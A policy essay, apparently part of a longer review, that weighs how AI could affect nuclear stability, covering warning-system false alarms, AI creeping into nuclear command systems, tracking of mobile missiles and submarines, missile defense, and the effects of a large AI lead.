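Several experts at a 2026 roundtable similarly described AI models as "spiky", meaning very good at some tasks and surprisingly poor at others, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026). A good overall score may therefore be a poor guide to how a model would perform in a missile warning center. These are expert judgments rather than measured error rates.

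A fair test would compare AI with the warning systems that states already have. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, notes that these use semi-automated technology to detect and track possible launches. In a paper for the roundtable, Austin Long, a former deputy director for strategic stability on the Pentagon's Joint Staff, judged that AI would add only modestly to the existing risk of a false alarm. Shaw and colleagues suggest having several different models vote. If each of three models gave a false alarm 1 percent of the time, and their mistakes were independent, at least two would be wrong together only about 3 times in 10,000. But the mistakes may well not be independent, because no large nuclear attack has ever happened and developers would have to train the models partly on artificial data. Models that learn from the same simulations may make the same mistakes.

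Davis expected widespread AI-supported ISR to affect regional stability within five to ten years, or between 2024 and 2029. That deployment has happened, at least in the United States. Long writes that the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency uses machine learning for much of its first look at satellite images, and that these images are the basis for much American nuclear and conventional targeting. He sees no dangerous results so far and thinks the software may help to prevent mistakes like the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

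An effect on stability is much harder to show. The nearest case is Ukraine's attack of June 1, 2025, when drones launched from civilian trucks struck five Russian air bases and reportedly damaged or destroyed nuclear-capable bombers. The attack showed that a state can damage part of a nuclear force with cheap conventional weapons. However, Shaw and colleagues do not attribute its success to AI-supported ISR, and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons, so Davis's forecast has been neither confirmed nor refuted.

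Davis wrote in March 2019 that decisions of war and peace "cannot, and will not" be left to predictive software. In the October version he kept "cannot" but dropped "will not". The prediction he dropped has so far held for the decision to launch nuclear weapons. In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi Jinping reached a non-binding agreement that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. Shanahan also points out that a similar commitment appeared in a draft of an American-led declaration on military AI but not in the published version.

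Other governments might decide differently. The Soviet Union built Perimetr, a system that would enable a nuclear launch without further orders from leaders once they had switched it on and certain conditions were met. Long thinks AI could appeal to a ruler who fears being killed in a first strike but trusts no successor. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, argue that AI could make nuclear threats more effective. One possible reason is that an automatic system strengthens deterrence by making retaliation more likely even if the leaders are dead. But it also removes the person who might recognize a false alarm.

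Specialists disagree about how far AI has already entered NC3. In September 2025 Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put it directly into these systems. Six months later the Federation of American Scientists reported that AI was already part of some NC3 components, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* also describes the process as under way. Some of the disagreement is probably about definitions. Long counts software that sorts satellite images for targeting as part of nuclear planning, while Shanahan would probably call it an adjacent system. He considered it almost certain that AI would spread into adjacent systems.

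A promise to keep humans in charge of launches doesn't cover this kind of influence. Long's example is the "Black Book", the binder of reference material that supports an American president's nuclear decisions. Officials could put the same pages on a tablet, then add links to databases, then let the software suggest information the president hadn't asked for, and finally let it recommend a course of action. Each step looks reasonable, and even after the last one the president still decides. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, warn that existing AI could worsen human blind spots and flood leaders with information during a crisis.

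Shanahan therefore wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. He also wants governments to study these indirect effects now, because leaders in a crisis may have no time to ask how AI shaped their advice.

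## Can AI make nuclear forces vulnerable to a first strike?

Keeping humans in charge of launches doesn't help a state if an enemy can destroy its missiles before anyone orders a launch. In March 2019, Davis called the fear of such an attack the most fundamental way AI could erode stability.

Davis argued that AI could help ISR systems find and follow mobile missiles and, eventually, submarines. Precise weapons could then destroy most of these targets, and missile defenses could shoot down any missiles the victim still managed to launch. A rival that thought another state could do all this would fear a surprise attack, and it might hide its missiles, harden their shelters, build new kinds of weapons or move toward launch on warning. Davis saw one such reaction already under way. In March 2018 President Putin announced weapons that he called "invincible" against missile defenses, and he justified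 them as a way to preserve mutual vulnerability.

Technology that isn't good enough for an attacker to rely on can still frighten a rival who believes it works. In *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, a RAND Corporation report that Davis cites, Geist and Lohn (2018) wrote that a tracking system "needs only to be perceived as capable" to be destabilizing. They added that a nearly effective system might be more dangerous than one that works, presumably because its target would still have weapons and a reason to fire them quickly.

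Davis argued that a leader with slightly better odds of destroying nearly all of an opponent's weapons, and of shooting down the rest, would still be running a catastrophic risk, with no idea what would follow the war. This is the other reason he thought the calculus of deterrence "remains sturdy". Some strategists argue more generally that even a vulnerable arsenal deters strongly, a view that Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies describes in *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*.

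The fear and the reassurance are compatible. A government may be right to think an attack too risky, while its rival, which can't be sure of the government's intentions, prepares for one anyway. Deterrence then holds, but strategic stability gets worse. The reassurance also applies only to deliberate attacks, not to a war that begins with a false alarm. Davis's own historical example supports the fear better than the reassurance. He wrote that before Pearl Harbor, the United States knew Japan could send a fleet across the Pacific but misjudged how much risk Tokyo would accept.

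### The odds of a clean strike

Invented figures show how demanding a disarming strike is. State B has 100 launchers with one warhead each, and state A can destroy each launcher with a probability of 0.95. On average five survive. The chance that none survives is

0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.006, or 0.6 percent.

Now give A defenses that stop 80 percent of the surviving warheads. Each of B's launchers has a 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01 chance of getting its warhead through, so one arrives on average, and the chance that none does is

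0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37, or 37 percent.

A would be more likely than not to suffer a nuclear explosion. With the same defenses, it would need a 99.95 percent chance of destroying each launcher to have a 99 percent chance of escaping unharmed.

These results assume that failures are independent of each other. Suppose instead that A relies on a single tracking network, which finds every launcher 95 times in 100 and otherwise finds none because B has learned how to fool it. Five launchers still survive on average, but A now has a 95 percent chance of complete success. Otherwise the attack fails completely, and about 20 warheads get past A's defenses. A reckless leader might find that gamble more attractive, but nobody could confirm the 95 percent figure beforehand, since A can't rehearse the attack on B's real forces.

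Davis's reassurance also depends on what A would expect if it held back, so it is much stronger in peacetime than in a crisis, when it matters most. He compared an attack with continued peace, and by that comparison even one warhead is a disaster. In a severe crisis, A might instead compare striking first with being struck. If B fired all 100 missiles, 20 would get through A's defenses, compared with an average of one if A attacked first. If damage rises in proportion to the number of warheads, A would do better to strike first once it thought the chance of an attack by B was above 1 in 20.

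American strategists have long disagreed about the value of such a reduction. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, described the dispute in an interview for the 80,000 Hours podcast, recorded in November 2025. Most academics hold that an attacker gains nothing meaningful if 10 percent of a large arsenal still gets through. The "damage limitation" school, which has long guided US policy, sees a huge difference between losing two cities and losing twenty.

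### Silos and mobile missiles

Davis did no modeling of his own. For his claim that better odds of a disarming strike could change the calculation of risk, he cited a 2017 article by the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, who had estimated some of those odds. Their Belfer Center summary, *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, puts the chance that a warhead from an American submarine would destroy a hardened silo at about 9 percent in 1985 and about 90 percent today. Lieber and Press conclude that a plausible strike could eliminate 200 silos. At 90 percent, one warhead per silo would leave about 20 of the 200 intact, so the attacker would need at least two per silo, and even with two, an average of two silos would survive.

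This is good evidence that precise weapons can destroy what they are aimed at. It is weak evidence about AI, because Lieber and Press attribute the improvement to better submarine navigation and missile guidance. An attacker also knows where silos are, so the evidence doesn't settle the harder question of whether AI can find mobile launchers.

In the late 1980s, long before modern AI, an American research project called the Survivable Adaptive Planning Experiment sought to turn reconnaissance data into plans for B-2 bombers to attack Soviet mobile missiles, according to Geist and Lohn. It relied on expert systems, which are programs that reason from rules. In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition had enormous difficulty finding Iraq's mobile missiles. Lieber and Press think radar satellites, drones, ground sensors and faster data processing have since made hiding much harder. The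 Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) likewise describes a growing ability to attack nuclear forces "even though they are mobile". Davis's own source for the claim that AI could help to "find, fix, and finish" strategic weapons was a *Wired* article about finding missile sites in China, which are much easier targets than mobile launchers because they don't move.

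Winter-Levy and Lalwani doubt that AI will end nuclear deterrence, but they concede that it could make mobile missiles more vulnerable. The United States probably collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can review. China parades its launchers through Beijing, which gives developers pictures to train software on. An attacker also does not need to know exactly where a launcher is, because in most unclassified models the attacker bombards the whole area where it might be. AI could greatly reduce the number of warheads needed by narrowing that area.

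The size of the area depends on how long ago the launcher was last seen. A truck moving at 60 kilometers an hour could be anywhere within 30 kilometers after half an hour, a circle of about 2,800 square kilometers. After ten minutes, the circle is about 300 square kilometers. Faster software can remove the delay in reading an image, but it can't shorten the missile's flight. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, objects that an attacker has to track every launcher at once, pass the positions to its weapons and hit the launchers before they move. Submarines firing from close by on low trajectories could cut the flight to about ten minutes, but they would have to get within range without alarming anyone.

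The defender can also make the search harder with simple measures, such as hanging netting over roads, building decoys, and moving launchers in short bursts at night or under cloud. In a crisis it could attack the satellites. Winter-Levy and Lalwani stress that none of this requires AI as good as the attacker's.

AI may be easy to fool. At a RAND workshop in May 2017, a group made up mostly of nuclear specialists concluded that AI could track and target an opponent's retaliatory forces. A second group disagreed. It included a prominent expert on generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network learns to make fakes that another can't tell from real examples. This group thought nearly all machine learning was open to such deception, so states could use it to hide their launchers. The nuclear specialists knew the most about the launchers, but they may have known less than the second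 group about how AI fails. Geist and Lohn report no resolution, and a workshop is evidence only that informed people disagreed.

### Submarines

Davis was more tentative about submarines. He warned that assured retaliation would come into question "if it were eventually possible" to track them. A disarming strike against a state that keeps missiles at sea can't succeed unless the attacker can find its submarines. One submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, so a single submarine that survived could retaliate with more warheads than B's entire arsenal in the example above.

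Seawater blocks radar almost completely. Low-frequency sound travels well, but currents and the seabed distort it, and submarines are getting quieter as shipping makes the oceans noisier. Nuclear submarines are so hard to detect that they have collided with each other underwater. Winter-Levy's best case for AI is that software could combine many faint clues, including sounds, the disturbance a steel hull causes in the Earth's magnetic field, and the slight wake a submerged boat leaves on the surface. Underwater drones could patrol the gaps.

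He doubts this would be enough. Most of the drones have little endurance, and an opponent could sabotage sensors in its own waters or confuse them by playing recordings of a submarine. He cites a study by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least another 20 years. Horowitz also points to the limited power of underwater drones. Finding even British and Chinese submarines, which have to pass through known chokepoints, would require so many sensors that the attacker would need advances in batteries and miniaturized electronics as well as AI.

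The Cold War offers some evidence on the other side. Lieber and Press write that during certain periods the United States trailed every Soviet missile submarine at sea. Winter-Levy agrees that the US Navy was good at this from the 1960s to the 1980s, but thinks it was never good enough for a disarming strike. Soviet boats were noisy and had to leave through narrow passages, especially the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. This history shows that a country's submarines can become vulnerable without its rival inventing anything miraculous, though the same methods may not work against quiet boats in the open ocean.

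Pimpale (2026), a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, is more confident about detection in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*. He proposes large constellations of radar satellites to look for submarines' wakes. He also proposes satellites that use pulses of light, which could detect even a stationary submarine down to 200 meters in clear weather. But the radar method works only in certain conditions, and he accepts that both kinds of satellite would reveal submarines only temporarily. To follow them, the attacker would still need the underwater drones whose endurance the skeptics question.

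### Missile defense

Missile defense is the weakest part of Davis's technical case. A defender has less than half an hour to detect a launch, track perhaps hundreds of objects moving at 20 times the speed of sound and hit the right ones. According to Winter-Levy and Lalwani, American defenses could probably stop a single intercontinental missile but would be far less successful against a large salvo. Winter-Levy cites a possible cost of $3.5 trillion over 20 years for a system that might block North Korea's arsenal but could not block Russia's. The 80 percent in the example above is therefore generous.

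Better software would help missile defenses, but it needs real examples to learn to recognize decoys. Opponents have good reason to hide these examples or to stage misleading missile tests. They can also bypass the defenses. Russia, for example, is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that could carry a warhead across an ocean.

Overconfidence may be the greater danger. The Nautilus Institute's *The Role of Missile Defense in North East Asia* warns that leaders who overrate their defenses might provoke missile strikes those defenses can't stop. Horowitz has a similar concern that AI surveillance might make a military more willing to take chances in a crisis during the technology's early years, when people expect too much of it. Davis dwelt on the rival's perceptions, but the attacker's matter too, because his reassurance requires leaders to recognize that their odds are poor, and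 persuasive software could keep them from seeing this.

### What frightened states do

The best evidence for Davis's account of how rivals react comes from Russia. Around 2000, Moscow expected to protect its deterrent by relying on mobile missiles and scrapping its largest silo-based ones. It has since reinvested in silos with the Sarmat, a heavy missile that carries several warheads. Geist and Lohn link the change to fears that American sensors and weapons would find the mobile missiles. Because a silo probably couldn't survive a direct attack, they infer that Russia intends to launch the missiles while an attack is still under way. They see Poseidon, then known as Status-6, as another attempt to guarantee retaliation, although Western observers took it for a doomsday weapon.

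Geist and Lohn's evidence consists of Russia's choice of weapons and a long debate among Russian military analysts. It shows that fear can change a nuclear posture before anyone has demonstrated a disarming strike, though AI was only one of several causes of that fear, which also included American missile defenses. They also note that Washington wants to be able to track a minor nuclear power's mobile launchers, and that Russia and China worry that the same technology will eventually threaten them.

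Horowitz adds a consequence that Davis did not develop. He argues that states confident in their second-strike forces have little reason to use AI in dangerous ways in their nuclear systems, while those that doubt theirs may be tempted to automate. He suggests North Korea and perhaps Pakistan as candidates. If he is right, better American surveillance could lead a weaker state to automate more of its warning or launch procedures. Horowitz says the evidence is still too thin to settle the matter. Russia's interest in uncrewed nuclear weapons fits his argument, but it is a single case.

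Even successful protection creates risks. Trucks that drive faster have more accidents. Commanders who send fewer radio messages to avoid interception are harder to control. Winter-Levy and Lalwani acknowledge these dangers, so their confidence that the ability to retaliate will survive doesn't imply confidence in stability. A 2025 commentary from the Institute for Law & AI predicts that if artificial general intelligence does threaten deterrence, states will take high-risk steps to preserve their ability to strike.

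### A large lead in AI

Davis thought any advantage in military AI would be short-lived. He seems to have published nothing on the disarming strike since 2019. Much of the later argument is about whether he was right to assume that rivals would keep up.

AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and entrepreneur Alexandr Wang think a great power that developed superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, could gain an opportunity to disarm its rivals. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, treats this as an example of the hype about AI's power to transform deterrence. She contrasts it with later work by Geist, who argues that AI may do more for deception than for detection and so act as a "fog of war machine". She expects AI's effects on deterrence to vary, because a drone, a cyberattack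 and an intelligence report each affect it differently. This is a useful warning against sweeping claims, but her essay is conceptual and deals mainly with existing technology, so it can't rule out that a much more capable system could make a disarming strike possible.

AI has often progressed faster than forecast. Horowitz cites a 2017 survey in which the average AI researcher expected machines to do mathematical research in about 45 years, and they are already doing it. He acknowledges that his doubts about tracking would weaken if AI and related technologies advanced faster than most experts assume. But progress in mathematics does not make batteries last longer, and new sensors would take time to build and deploy even if AI designed them overnight.

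Winter-Levy thinks the outcome depends on whether AI improves faster than threatened states can adapt. He thinks a sudden advance in analyzing data that the United States already collects could be especially dangerous, because other states might not notice it, whereas they would see a new network of ocean sensors and have time to respond. An unnoticed advance would cause less fear at first, so it doesn't fit Davis's account, in which the rival becomes alarmed early. It would also give the attacker a period in which the victim had taken no precautions.

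Pimpale bases his case on cost. If an interceptor costs $10 million and the missile it stops costs $1 million, the defender can't afford to keep up. He predicts that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware about tenfold for the country in the lead. At $100,000 per interceptor, the defender would have the advantage. The leader could then afford satellites to watch the oceans and roads, along with tens of thousands of interceptors in space, while its rival still paid the old prices for new missiles.

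Pimpale's figures don't quite support a tenfold saving. They come from two American launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, which spend 28 to 48 percent of their money on research and development and another 21 or 22 percent on administration and sales. The remaining 31 to 51 percent goes on production. If AI eliminated every other cost, the total would fall by a factor of only two or three. Pimpale expects production to become cheaper too, and gives the example of satellite instruments that sell for over $100,000 but contain a few thousand dollars' worth of parts. He may be right, but the tenfold figure depends on similar savings across the whole supply chain. He also leaves out the price of decoys, which may be the cheapest way for a poorer state to keep competing.

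Pimpale agrees with Davis that rivals would fear a first-strike capability before it existed. Tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit would be impossible to hide, and a rival would probably have years to react while the leading state was still launching them. The rival could build more submarines, but adopting launch on warning would be quicker and far cheaper.
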